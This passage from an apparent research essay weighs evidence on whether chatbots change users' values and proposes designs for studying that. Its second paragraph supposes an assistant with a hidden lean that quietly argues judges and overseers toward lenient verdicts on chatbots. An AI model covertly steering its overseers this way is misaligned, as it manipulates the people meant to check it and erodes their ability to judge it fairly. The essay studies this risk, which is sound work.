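The result is little evidence about whether using AI changes people's values, because all three groups used a chatbot throughout, so any general effect of doing so would not show up in comparisons between them. *Tailored to you* gives a reason to take such effects seriously. Its 992 participants asked chatbots for advice over five days, and several changes in how they interacted with the chatbots came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalization. To detect such changes in judges' verdicts, a study needs a group that uses AI less, as in the encouragement and staggered designs.

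The experiment tests a hidden lean in an assistant that people already use. For overseers, such an assistant might quietly favor lenient verdicts on chatbots. The effect would probably be larger than 0.034 SD, because an overseer's work gives the assistant chances to argue for its view that the voters' conversations lacked. A judge who asks an assistant about the tenant's threatening letter has raised the question of acceptable conduct herself, and she may raise it again with the next case. She also wants reasons, so the assistant can argue at length without seeming to change the subject. Her situation is closer to the social media test than to the basic income one, and new conversations could renew the effect before it fades.

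Other differences make the comparison less certain. Basic income is a single policy, and Velez and colleagues chose it because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move. They expected smaller effects on more polarized issues. Professional judges may be harder to persuade than volunteers from a voter list because they have written guidelines, practice and colleagues, or easier if they treat the assistant as part of their job and have less reason to suspect it.

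The three survey questions also can't distinguish a change in values from a change in factual beliefs. Someone who hears that a basic income doesn't discourage work may support it more while caring about the same things as before. This is a particular concern because chatbots seem to persuade mainly by supplying claims. To help tell the two apart, a study of overseers could repeat the hidden-lean design with a fixed case panel that includes cases stating all the relevant facts.
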